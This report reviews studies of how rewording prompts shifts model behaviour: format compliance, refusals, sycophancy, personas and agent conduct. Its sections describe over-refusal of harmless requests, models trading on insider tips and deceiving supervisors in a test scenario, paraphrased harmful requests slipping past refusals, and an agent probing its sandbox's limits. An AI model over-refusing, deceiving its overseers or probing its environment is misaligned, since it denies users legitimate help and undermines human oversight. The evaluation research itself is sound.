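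In the essay experiment that compared the system prompt with the user's message, Eliav also varied the layout of the rules. The rules set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and listed words to use or avoid. The same rules appeared as markdown (text with symbols that mark headings and bullets), plain text, continuous prose or a table.

For four of the five models, the choice between prose and plain text changed compliance by only about one percentage point at 40 and at 80 rules. The exception was Gemini Flash, whose compliance at 40 rules was 18.1 points lower when the rules were in prose. Eliav read the affected answers and found that many contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. The prose layout seems to have triggered a malfunction that an average across the models would have hidden.

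The number of rules had a much larger effect than their layout. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays when there were 10 rules, in 23.8% when there were 40, and in none when there were 80. An operator with a long list of format rules would probably gain more from deleting some of them than from rewriting the list.

Benchmarks for system prompts also tend to use realistic rules without rewording them. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has system prompts with rules about output structure, language and working silently. It deliberately pairs rules that agents are known to break with user requests that pressure them to do so. Each test case has one fixed system prompt, so a good score shows only that an agent can follow the rule under pressure in that wording. Adding a few equivalent versions of each prompt would take fairly little extra work and would test whether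 agents also follow the rule in other wordings.

### Retries, reminders and training

Dong and colleagues tried several ways to make models more reliable across versions of a prompt, including extra training and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the system discards those that break the rule. They counted a prompt as passed if any of its answers passed, and the gains leveled off at around 12 answers.

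Retries remove most failures that are due to noise, so those left after 12 attempts are mainly on prompts that the model almost never gets right. If a model passes a prompt on half its attempts, the chance that all 12 fail is about 1 in 4,000, but if it passes on only 5% of attempts, that chance is 54%.

An operator can use this method only if its own software can check whether an answer is acceptable. This is easy for a word limit or valid JSON but much harder for a rule about tone. Where the check is possible, the safeguard works under any wording, though it requires more computation and sometimes slows the reply.

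Making the rule more prominent may also help. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models format rules alongside other tasks, such as math problems. The models complied 67% to 72% of the time when five math problems followed the original request. They complied 93% to 100% of the time when Mittal put the rule under a heading that marked it as important and added a reminder at the end.

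However, the first prompt included the writing task that originally came with the rule, and the second dropped it, so some of the improvement may come from the lighter workload. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the heading and the reminder. With the extra work, compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end of an answer, such as a required closing phrase, and held up well for bans on commas or particular words. This pattern is tentative because there were only six prompts for each type of rule, but it suggests that reminders would be worth testing first on rules that apply at the end of an answer.

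Following a format rule may also make a model's answers less accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93.3% of single math problems with no format rule, but scored 26.7% on sets of three problems with a rule and a reminder. These two conditions differ in the number of problems as well as the presence of a rule. The score was also higher for five problems, at 53.7%, which is hard to explain if the rule simply used up the model's capacity. It is safest for an operator to recheck the quality of the answers as well as their format after adding a reminder.

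NVIDIA's technical documentation page *prompt sensitivity* traces some format failures to training data in which every problem has the same style of introduction and the same format instruction. A model trained on such data can still solve a problem after a small change of wording, but it puts the answer in the wrong format. Developers can train on many versions of the introduction and format instruction, since varying them doesn't change the problem.

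It is less certain whether such training helps with wordings the developer did not think of. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tests PPCL, a method that penalizes a model during training when its probabilities for the possible answers differ between equivalent prompts. On Llama models, PPCL produced the most consistent answers of the methods compared on the validation prompts, but it lost that lead on the test prompts, which used unfamiliar wordings and tasks. On Qwen models, it did not lead even on the validation prompts. The answers were short labels, so the result may not apply to longer formats. It is still relevant to operators, whose instructions will usually use wordings the model did not see in training.

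## Refusal across 200 versions of an insider-trading scenario

A model should sometimes refuse a task, for example when the task would require it to break the law, and the operator then needs it to refuse however someone words the task. In early 2026 the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, tested this with 200 versions of a well-known insider-trading scenario.

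### The scenario and its variants

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn released the scenario in November 2023, in a paper on whether language models deceive their users under pressure. The model plays a trading agent at a company facing bankruptcy. A colleague sends it a tip about a surprise merger and adds that management will be unhappy if anyone discovers they acted on insider information. The agent can buy the shares, which is illegal, or decline. GPT-4 was willing to buy the shares and deceive its supervisors.

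Aithos, in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, generated 200 variants of the published prompt that were meant to be equivalent, 50 in each of four length classes. It ran each variant 100 times on each model, for a total of 20,000 runs per model, and counted a run as a violation if the model traded on the tip.

The 200 versions reword a test scenario that gives the agent a job, as an operator's system prompt would, but also includes market news and messages from colleagues. The results therefore can't show what would happen if an operator wrote "Never trade on insider information" in 200 ways.

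### What the models did

Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time under every wording. After 100 refusals in a row, the true violation rate for any single wording could still be as high as about 3%, but a rate near that across all the wordings would have produced hundreds of violations.

Llama 3.3 traded on the tip in about 85% of runs with the published wording, yet it refused on most of the variants. Qwen 3's violation rate was about 30% on the published prompt and the variants closest to it, but near zero on most variants. Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen 2 also had their highest violation rates near the original wording. Llama 2 was the exception, as its violation rate rose with prompt length.

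Gaps this large can't be explained by run-to-run noise. If the true rate is 85%, the rate measured over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The average for a whole length class is less certain than one would expect from 5,000 runs, because those runs cover only 50 wordings. If the model always violates on 15 of them and never on the other 35, the class averages 30%, but a new set of 50 wordings could easily average 20% or 40%.

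Aithos had already found large differences between wordings in November 2025, in *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*. That study tested seven models on 36 versions of the scenario, with 300 runs per version. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b (an open model from OpenAI) always refused. For Llama 3.3, the highest and lowest violation rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. To check how much rates varied by chance, Aithos also ran the original version in six batches of 300, and those six rates were much closer together.

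Some of the changes in the earlier study were tiny. When Aithos changed only the name of the agent's employer, which should have no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable, Llama 3.3 committed violations in 43.0% of runs for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management.

### Why the published wording might do worst

Aithos suggests that the published text entered the models' training data. A model that has read a paper in which an AI trades on a tip may continue the same prompt in the same way, while a reworded prompt does not trigger the association. A shorter post about the study, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, describes published prompts as attractors. The published text included a canary string, a marker for text that developers should leave out of training, but a developer can miss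 it, and other copies of the prompt may lack it.

The timing of two models' training gives a rough test of this explanation. Llama 2 shows no peak near the original, which fits, because Meta released it in July 2023, before the scenario was public. But Claude 3 Haiku does show the peak, even though Anthropic gives August 2023 as the end of its training data, also before publication. Unless later text reached Claude 3 Haiku in some other way, something else must have caused its peak.

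The effect of the company name also fits poorly with the memorization explanation. WhiteStone is the name in the published scenario, so a model repeating memorized text should violate most often with that name. Llama 3.3 violated 11 points more often with Phoenix, a difference of more than three standard errors.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader version of the mechanism by training small models from scratch. They wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave in particular situations, and made these about 1% of one model's training text. On questions about those situations, that model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On questions about topics the documents did not cover, both models chose it 40% of the time.

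Training on documents about AI misbehavior can make a model misbehave more, and the effect can stay mostly within the topic of those documents, as Aithos's explanation requires. But six points is a small increase for an average of 2,780 documents per question. After further training on safe and helpful conversations, the model trained with the extra documents chose misaligned options less often than the one trained without them, although Tice and colleagues found that other ways of adding the documents caused a lasting increase. The effect could still be stronger when a model is given an exact prompt from its training data.

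Prompt length is a simpler explanation, and it may be enough to explain Llama 2's results. It can't explain a peak near the original prompt, because a pure length effect would keep raising or lowering the refusal rate as the prompt grew.

Short versions may also leave out details that matter. Scheurer and colleagues found that the violation rate changed with the pressure on the agent, the instructions about breaking the law and the likelihood of getting caught. If a short version drops the threat of bankruptcy, the agent has less reason to trade, so the violation rate should be lower. Such omissions could explain low rates in the shorter classes but not a fall in the longer ones, which have room for every detail of the original. Longer versions might instead add details that make the crime more obvious.

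Even rewrites of similar length can make the trade more or less tempting. In the published message, the colleague heard the tip from "a reliable source". In a rewrite that Aithos printed in the November study, the tip comes from "a contact", the announcement is due tomorrow, and the loss on the shares is 8% instead of 7%. Trading is illegal in both versions, so the correct decision is the same, but a trader might reasonably find one tip more convincing. Small changes like these could explain part of the spread, but probably not a swing from near zero to 85%.

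Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve training data, is that the original prompt was unusually effective. Researchers who want to demonstrate a kind of misbehavior have good reason to publish a prompt that reliably produces it, and most rewordings of such a prompt would produce less misbehavior. This explanation is weaker because the original paper demonstrated the behavior on GPT-4, and a wording that works on one model often has little effect on another.

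*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a gap between scores on published and reworded text doesn't prove memorization. The study used reworded factual and mathematical questions, which count as user requests. On one set of math problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% in the published wording and 89.7% on average when the paraphrases were included. Memorization could explain that gap, but it would not explain why taking the majority answer across wordings corrected 22.4% of the problems the model got wrong in the published wording.

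Exposure to the published text is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of Llama 3.3's failures. A better test would use a new, unpublished scenario and compare models trained before and after its release. The training data would be the likely cause if the earlier models responded similarly to the original wording and its variants, while the later models committed violations more often on the original.

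Claude Sonnet 4's refusals could come from having learned this particular dilemma, since its training ended long after the scenario came out. Aithos takes them as a sign that the model has learned the rule and not just the prompt. They are strong evidence about insider trading in this setting but weaker evidence about other crimes.

### Refusals that change without any rewording

Many refusal tests run each request only once, but the result can change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four open models, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer, on 876 harmful requests at four temperatures and with five random seeds (numbers that determine a run's random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 combinations, even though the wording never changed.

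For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time with all temperatures pooled. Agreement was 98.7% when the model always picked its most likely next word and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0.

These figures give a baseline for studies of rewording. If one run has a 92.5% chance of matching the usual verdict, two runs of the same request will disagree up to about 14% of the time. An experimenter who ran two wordings once each could therefore see the verdict change on about one request in seven even if the wording had no effect. Aithos avoids this problem by running each wording 100 times. *The Instability of Safety* recommends one run at the most predictable setting, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

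### Harmless requests refused in some wordings

A company that runs a help desk is more likely to notice the opposite error, in which the model refuses a harmless request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduced ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of five variants, to find requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. ParaGuard varies the wording of the user's request rather than the operator's instructions.

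Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused harmless requests at similar rates overall, but they differed greatly in how consistently they treated variants of the same request. The usual measure, a single false-refusal rate, doesn't capture this difference. For example, a model that refuses all five variants of one request in ten has the same 10% rate as a model that refuses one of the five variants of every second request. Rephrasing a refused request doesn't help with the first model, but it nearly always gets an answer from the second.

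It is less clear how much of the inconsistency comes from equivalent wordings. ParaGuard measures how similar two sentences are by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Identical sentences score 1, but a variant can pass with a score of only 0.60. Two different questions on the same topic may well score that high, such as how to store bleach safely and which products are dangerous to store near it.

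ParaGuard also allows variants that soften or harden a keyword. Replacing "kill the program" with "close the program" leaves the request unchanged, so it fairly tests whether an alarming word causes a refusal. But a harsher word can also suggest a worse intention, and a refusal may then be reasonable because the request has changed. The study therefore can't reliably measure how often wording alone causes refusals. The difference between Mistral and Qwen is harder to dismiss, since both models received the same variants.

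*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design on models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms, including a paraphrase, a translation and an indirect version, and gave the same texts to every model. An LLM judge found that 91.9% of the paraphrases kept the original intent. The researchers also tested 250 harmless requests in the same forms. The table's last column gives the share of these that a model answered in the original form but refused in at least one other.

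| Model | Harmful requests refused, original | Harmful requests refused, paraphrase | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 87.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 88.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 77.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 78.9% | 18.0% |

Paraphrasing changed the average refusal rate by at most 2.4 points, but responses to individual requests varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.6% of the harmful requests in some of their five forms but not in others, and the two GPT models did so for 15% to 18%. Changes toward and away from refusal mostly canceled out in the average.

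To check for noise, Zhou and colleagues ran each original harmful request five times at temperature zero on two of the models. No request that got a safe answer the first time got a harmful one later. They did not report such a check for the harmless requests, so some of the new refusals in the last column could be noise. The column also includes translations and indirect versions, so it overstates the effect of ordinary paraphrasing.

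Older models refused harmless requests far more often. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on harmless classification tasks in nine wordings, often after telling the model to adopt a persona. When given a persona and asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Wording and persona mattered less in more capable models, although some Gemma 2 models refused more than their predecessors.

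### Refusal in the models of 2026

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They put each question to gpt-oss-120b in nine phrasings, three times per city. The model never refused when asked to list a few well-regarded options, but it refused 64% to 84% of the time when asked which doctor or nursing home it would pick for a family member or trust most.

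With 300 answers per phrasing for each service, noise is not a plausible explanation. The phrasings are not strictly equivalent, though, because a list of well-regarded nursing homes is information, while an answer about trust is the model's own judgment. A person looking for a nursing home would probably not care about the distinction.

A smaller test in the same study is closer to what operators do. Ibrahim and Zaki wanted the names of individual doctors and added different instructions to the question. An instruction requiring individual doctors rather than practices raised refusals from 22 of 108 answers to between 61 and 68. An instruction to give a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice did not cause a similar rise, although it would produce nearly the same names. Both instructions were part of the user's request, but a company could put either in a system prompt.

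In Aithos's November study, gpt-oss-120b refused insider trading in every version of the scenario. It was less consistent on harmless questions about doctors, where its refusals varied with phrasing. GPT-5.6 Terra, a proprietary model from 2026, rarely refused any of the recommendation questions, so its refusals varied much less.

The results on harmful requests are mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models in 60 languages, using translated requests built from templates. On one benchmark, six of the seven complied with harmful requests less often under paraphrased templates than under the main template. On another, paraphrasing raised compliance. These results don't show that rewording a harmful request generally makes it more likely to succeed.

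With enough variants, however, some will get past a model's refusals. Three of the models gave a harmful answer to at least one variant of every request they had refused in its original form. The benchmark had over 800 translated variants per original request, which differed in language and detail as well as phrasing, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, checked whether newer models' refusals vary when the same prompt is repeated. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered each of several thousand benchmark prompts once. They refused very little on the older collections of harmless requests. Jordan then ran each refused prompt four more times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts received both refusals and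 other replies.

About half of Opus 5's refusals in that study came from a filter on incoming requests rather than from the model. Jordan logged these blocks separately, but a test that records only whether the user got an answer would count them together with the model's own refusals. If the refusal rate changes after a company rewords its instructions, the filter may be responsible. A later update to the filter could change the rate again, even if the instructions and the model stay the same.

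## Tone, honesty and agent conduct under reworded prompts

Refusals are usually easy to identify, but honesty, warmth and good conduct come in degrees. Researchers need a rating scale and often an LLM judge to score them. Both add noise, which can hide a wording effect or be mistaken for one.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

ARENA, an AI safety training program, ended its eighth course in June 2026 with a week of short projects, according to the *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*. One team tested whether rewording prompts changes how models behave on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team applied 26 variations to seven base prompts and tested 14 models, running each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. They varied only user prompts, so the results don't show what happens when an operator rewords an instruction such as "Do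 not flatter the user."

The 20 runs of each base prompt measured the noise, meaning how much scores varied when the wording stayed the same. Rewording changed scores on the sycophancy test by more than the noise. This was less clear for honesty and persuasion, and nearly every test, model and type of variation gave inconsistent results.

Four runs per variation is very few. Suppose a model's score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The base prompt's average over 20 runs then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a variation's average over four runs has one of 5 points, so a single variation must differ from the base prompt by about 11 points to stand out from chance. Even if wording had no effect, one or two of the 26 variations would pass that threshold, and the highest and lowest averages would typically be 20 points apart. The 26 averages taken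 together can still show that wording matters, but not which wordings are responsible.

Sycophancy may have shown the clearest effect because it is a response to how the user comes across. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it varies with whether the user asks a question or makes a statement, whose perspective the message takes and how certain the user sounds. Rewording a prompt to make the user sound surer keeps the question the same but changes something the model reacts to, so some of the effect may come from a change in meaning.

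In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) separated the effect of a social cue from the effect of its wording on nine open models. They added a cue to the user's prompt, such as a plea for reassurance, and then reworded it. On a set of statements that contain unsupported assumptions, asking for reassurance raised the share that models agreed with by 22.4 percentage points in the original wording and by an average of 19.8 points in two paraphrases. An instruction to judge independently lowered the share by 19.6 and 18.2 points respectively. Across three cues and two datasets, the average effect of the paraphrases was always within 2.6 points of the original's. Averaging can hide a difference between the two paraphrases, but the cue clearly mattered more than its wording.

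The ARENA team found no general trend with model capability, but their design would make one hard to see. Each variation got only four runs, so a model whose answers vary more between identical runs will also look more sensitive to wording. A model that is almost never sycophantic will look stable because its score has little room to change, as with Qwen3-Coder-Next on the marker rule. There may also be no simple trend. In Huang and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from each other.

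### Agents that decide what to do

*Read and Ignore*, published in November 2026, tested ten models as agents in four public-service scenarios where they could read records and make decisions. When the prompt was open-ended, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or took on a task of their own in only 18.7%. When the prompt gave them an explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

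That main pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompts, but other behavior changed. One model's boundary probing (testing the limits of what it could do in its environment) fell from between 2.7 and 3.7 turns per run to between 0.0 and 0.1. Another model's rate of producing files rose from 53% to between 80% and 100%.

The second change, in how many runs had files, is less certain than it looks because there were few reworded runs. If the true rate were 53%, at least eight of ten runs would have files about 8% of the time, and all ten would have them about 0.2% of the time. The drop in probing is harder to dismiss. Rewording reduced probing by at least 96% in this one model, while giving agents a realistic scenario instead of an empty sandbox reduced it by 60% across the study.

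Staff in public services write such prompts, so this evidence is closer to operator instructions than most of the evidence on user requests. An institution that tested the probing model in only one wording could conclude that it probes constantly or hardly ever, depending on the wording. The study recommends that institutions run its test on their own records before they buy a system. Running the test in several wordings would also help.

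Rewording changed the behavior of a more tightly specified agent much less. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose language model uses tools to reason about the shape of a data series. Its developers rephrased the tool-use policy in the system prompt, which is operator text. Accuracy at reading the shapes rose by 0.17 points on climate data and 1.71 on traffic data, and fell by 1.95 on energy data. But accuracy is an indirect measure of whether the model followed the policy, since an agent can use the wrong tool and still give the right answer.

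### Role descriptions with the same information

Many operators give a model a role, as do researchers who use models in place of human participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested how much the wording of such a role matters. One version began "You are participating", another "Imagine you are a person" and a third "You have been recruited". The layout of the demographic details and the task instructions also changed, but the information did not.

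The outcome was a fidelity score called PAS, which compares simulated participants with real ones on the hypotheses that a human study tested. For example, if people in the original study gave more money when someone was watching, the simulated participants should too. The score does not measure how convincingly a model sounds like a particular person, such as a 40-year-old nurse.

The researchers also compared four agent designs, which gave the model different kinds of description. The table shows how many percentage points the score moved in each case.

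| Model | Human study | Range across three wordings | Range across four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Study 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Study 8 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Study 2 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Study 8 | 13.3 | 24.4 |

The design mattered more than the wording in all four rows, but only slightly more in the first. Four draws from a bell curve span about 1.2 times as much as three, so a range of 2.4 points across three wordings corresponds to about 2.9 across four. DeepSeek also moved by 13.3 points on Study 8, a large change for a role description that contains the same facts. It moved by only 1.3 points on Study 2, so an operator can't assume a role that is stable on one task will be stable on the next.

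In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) did many more runs. They told seven models to act as a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and wrote each persona as text, as reworded text in a different order, and as a list of ratings on a seven-point scale. Each model then described a workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. They ran each combination 50 times.

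The choice among the three versions explained only 0.5% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, compared with 92.3% for the choice of persona. The personas were so far apart, with average scores of 1.2 for low and 29.0 for high, that almost any other factor would explain a small share. For the moderate persona, the average still differed between versions: 21.1 with the original text, 19.3 with the reworded text and 15.1 with the ratings.

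The high persona showed the opposite pattern, with the ratings producing the highest score, 30.1, against 28.2 and 28.6 for the two texts. The statistical model behind the 0.5% assumes that each version shifts every persona's score by the same amount. If a version lowers one persona's score and raises another's, most of its effect counts as unexplained variance.

The two text versions differed from each other by 1.8 points for the moderate persona and 0.4 for the high one. An operator who wants a middling trait, such as "fairly formal", may therefore see more change from rewording than one who wants an extreme. The gap was larger for the ratings, which is relevant to fixed settings. The model still has to interpret a rating in a prompt, such as 4 out of 7, even though the number looks precise.

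Two other studies also found that a persona's content usually matters more than its phrasing. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compared prompts for highly conscientious and unconscientious personalities, written in poetic, academic and childlike styles and with the adjectives in different orders. On most safety benchmarks, the two personalities' average scores differed by more than one standard deviation (a Cohen's d above 1). Scores can still overlap at that distance. If they follow bell curves and d is 1, then in about a quarter of random pairs with one score from each personality, the order would be the reverse of the averages. The researchers pooled the rewordings with repeated runs, so the overlap comes partly from random variation between runs.

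In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a persona in the system message, as an operator would. Four models traded a single stock for 102 days as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. The researchers also tested two equivalent descriptions of each persona. Results differed more between personas than between descriptions of the same persona in 15 of 16 comparisons, including all eight based on trades rather than returns.

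This is an easy test to pass, since an overconfident investor and a loss-averse one ought to behave very differently. The repeated runs also show how much a model's behavior can vary under one fixed description. When GPT-5.4 mini was told to be overconfident, its final return on Tesla had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across five runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same persona, bought Tesla shares on all 102 days in each of its five runs.

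### Few tests of tone instructions

Few experiments compare equivalent wordings of a tone instruction. No published test seems to have reworded an ordinary system prompt line such as "Be friendly but professional" several ways and measured warmth, formality or length. Operators often write such lines, and tone instructions in a system prompt contributed to the problems with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

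The closest published test is a check by Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They mainly compared the interpersonal advice a model gives when it answers in English as, for instance, "a native Korean speaker" with the advice it gives when it answers in Korean and the answer is translated, and found that the two differ. To see whether this difference depended on how the persona line was worded, they tried three versions on two models, with 100 questions and 12 languages. The first described the model only as a native speaker, the second added that it "grew up using that language" and the third that it "currently uses that language".

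GPT-4o rated the advice on five-point scales. Under all three versions, the advice was more direct, less formal and less concrete than the translated advice. It was also less emotionally expressive and less attentive to the other person's feelings, but these two differences weakened under the third version. In the main experiment, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of 58 of 60 differences, so the ratings don't depend much on the judge.

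The three lines are not quite equivalent, since a person can grow up with a language and stop using it. Won and Hu also compared each version with the translated advice, not with the other versions. An effect can be significant under one wording and not under another even when the two wordings barely differ. The check is therefore fair evidence that formality and directness are stable under small changes to a persona line, but only weak evidence that emotional tone is less stable.

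*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured warmth under different system prompts, although the prompts asked for different things. Eight models each talked with a simulated user for ten turns, and an LLM judge scored sycophancy and whether the model responded suitably to the user's feelings. A system prompt that put accuracy first made every model less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the warmth test in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5% under the baseline prompt. The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, which probably explains part of the change.

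The researchers then used four models and 200 scenarios to check whether the colder tone came from their particular wording. A three-sentence accuracy prompt still made three of the four models colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth made two of them colder. An operator who edits an instruction about accuracy should therefore also check the tone of the answers, even if the edit doesn't mention tone.

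A small effect of wording on warmth would be hard to detect in a test of this size because the results are noisy. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the same prompts, the failure rate for warmth changed by 4 to 11 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for sycophancy. The change from 5.5% to 41.8% is far larger than that, but a five-point difference between two equivalent tone instructions would be indistinguishable from noise.

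The length of a conversation can matter more than the wording of a persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also had models keep up their personas for 18 turns while other models rated how strongly the symptoms showed. For the high-symptom persona, the rating fell by 4.0 points between turns 6 and 18 with the original text and by 3.7 with the reworded text. In the single-answer experiment, the two texts had produced scores only half a point apart on the same 36-point scale. The models' own questionnaire answers hardly changed over the conversation, so asking a model whether it was still in character would not have revealed the decline.

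## Rewordings that also change what is asked

Many of the rewordings in these experiments also changed the request slightly. For example, the explanatory version of the marker rule added a reason. If two versions require different things, a model that behaves differently under them may be following both correctly. A study that counts this difference as a wording effect makes the model look less reliable than it is, and can give a good score to a model that ignores the operator's changes.

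### Small words with different force

Engineers who write internet standards dealt with this problem by defining their terms. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, reserves "must" for absolute requirements. "Should" and "recommended" both allow exceptions for good reasons that the reader has weighed carefully, and "may" marks something optional. By these definitions, an operator who changes "must" to "should" in a system prompt turns a rule into a strong default.

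In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models the job of a purchasing assistant, with a system prompt that emphasized low cost. The prompt also included a note from the legal department about an environmental regulation that favored certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers tried seven verbs in the note and different levels of fine, with 25 runs for each combination.

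When the note mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models chose a certified supplier about as often under "should use" and "expects" as under "requires", "mandates" and "must use", with differences of at most six percentage points. Changing the verb to "recommends" or "encourages" lowered the rate by 12 to 96 points in ten models. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 100% to 4%, while gpt-oss-120b stayed at 100% under all seven verbs.

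Most models therefore treated "should" almost like "must" and "recommend" as much weaker, although Bradner gives "should" and "recommended" the same force. Grok's drop is a failure only if the seven verbs mean the same thing. A regulation that recommends certified suppliers leaves the buyer free to choose, and the operator had asked for good value, so the cheaper supplier was a reasonable choice. gpt-oss-120b was more stable but arguably read the note less accurately.

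Okamoto and colleagues also compared three broader framings of the regulation. They describe its content as constant across all three, but one framing added that the regulation was not mandatory. With no fine, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the two models that complied most often overall, went from 100% compliance under the direct command to 0% under this version. Scoring that as non-compliance makes little sense, because the prompt allows any supplier.

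*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models also relied on particular words when judging whether a sentence expressed an obligation. They were significantly less likely to identify one when researchers replaced "must" or "have to" with words such as "recommend" or "suggest", even when the context clearly involved a duty. An operator who softens a rule to sound polite may unintentionally make it optional.

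"Avoid" is also weaker than "never", because it can leave the model a choice, as in the airline's weather rule. But this can't explain every gap between such wordings, since one of Zhan and colleagues' two "avoid" sentences did better than their "never" sentence.

Other additions change which cases a rule covers or what the model has to look out for. Adding "except for canceled flights" to "Do not offer refunds" permits refunds that the original rule forbids. Adding "but watch for misuse" to "Answer questions about cleaning products" hints at danger and gives the model an extra task, so some additional refusals would be sensible.

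### The same rule with a different suggestion

Two logically equivalent sentences can lead a reader to different conclusions. People rate ground beef more highly when it is described as 75% lean than when it is described as 25% fat. One explanation is that "lean" sounds better. Another is that a speaker who chooses to mention leanness implies that the meat is leaner than usual, and listeners reasonably take this into account.

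In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, called information equivalence. Two descriptions meet it only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether such effects arise because people pick up on what a sentence implies. In one experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read the reverse. All of them then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who did not cite these sentences as influencing their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. The gap was smaller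 among those who did cite them (51% and 29%). People who scored higher on a separate test of inferring such implications were more likely to choose the group that the sentence made the standard.

These experiments involved people, and models may not process implications the same way. But the results show that sensitivity to wording can come from understanding language well. Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt says, "Answer questions about doses if a customer asks." If "if" is changed to "even if", the instruction still requires the same answers in the same circumstances, but it now suggests that such questions are a reason for caution. A model might respond by adding more warnings, which neither version forbids. The extra warnings can still be a problem, because the operator may not have meant to suggest anything. The operator can fix this by removing the hint or by stating how many warnings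 the answer should include.

Okamoto and colleagues found a possible example when they varied the word for the financial penalty for breaking the regulation. With a medium-sized penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of runs when the prompt called it a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". They suggest that words from commerce make a penalty seem like a price that a company may choose to pay. The result for "charge" fits this explanation, but the 60% compliance for "surcharge", which also comes from commerce, does not. Each rate has a standard error of nine or ten points, so the pattern is uncertain.

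### Biology questions under five system prompts

*RefusalBench* (May 2026) included a test that changed operator text. Five models answered 36 biology prompts under a baseline system prompt and four alternative framings. Each model answered each prompt five times per framing, giving 180 answers per model per framing. The fourth alternative told the model to refuse if in doubt.

| Model | Refused, baseline | Refused, first three alternatives | Refused, "if in doubt" |
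|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4–100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6–87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 4.4–15.0% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0% | 86.7% |

Nova Pro has by far the widest range, but most of that range comes from following a different instruction. An operator who tells a model to refuse if in doubt presumably wants more refusals, but the size of the increase is harder to defend. Nova refused in 156 of 180 runs, and 60 of the 180 used prompts that *RefusalBench* classes as benign. Even if Nova refused in all 120 other runs, it must have refused in at least 36 of the benign ones.

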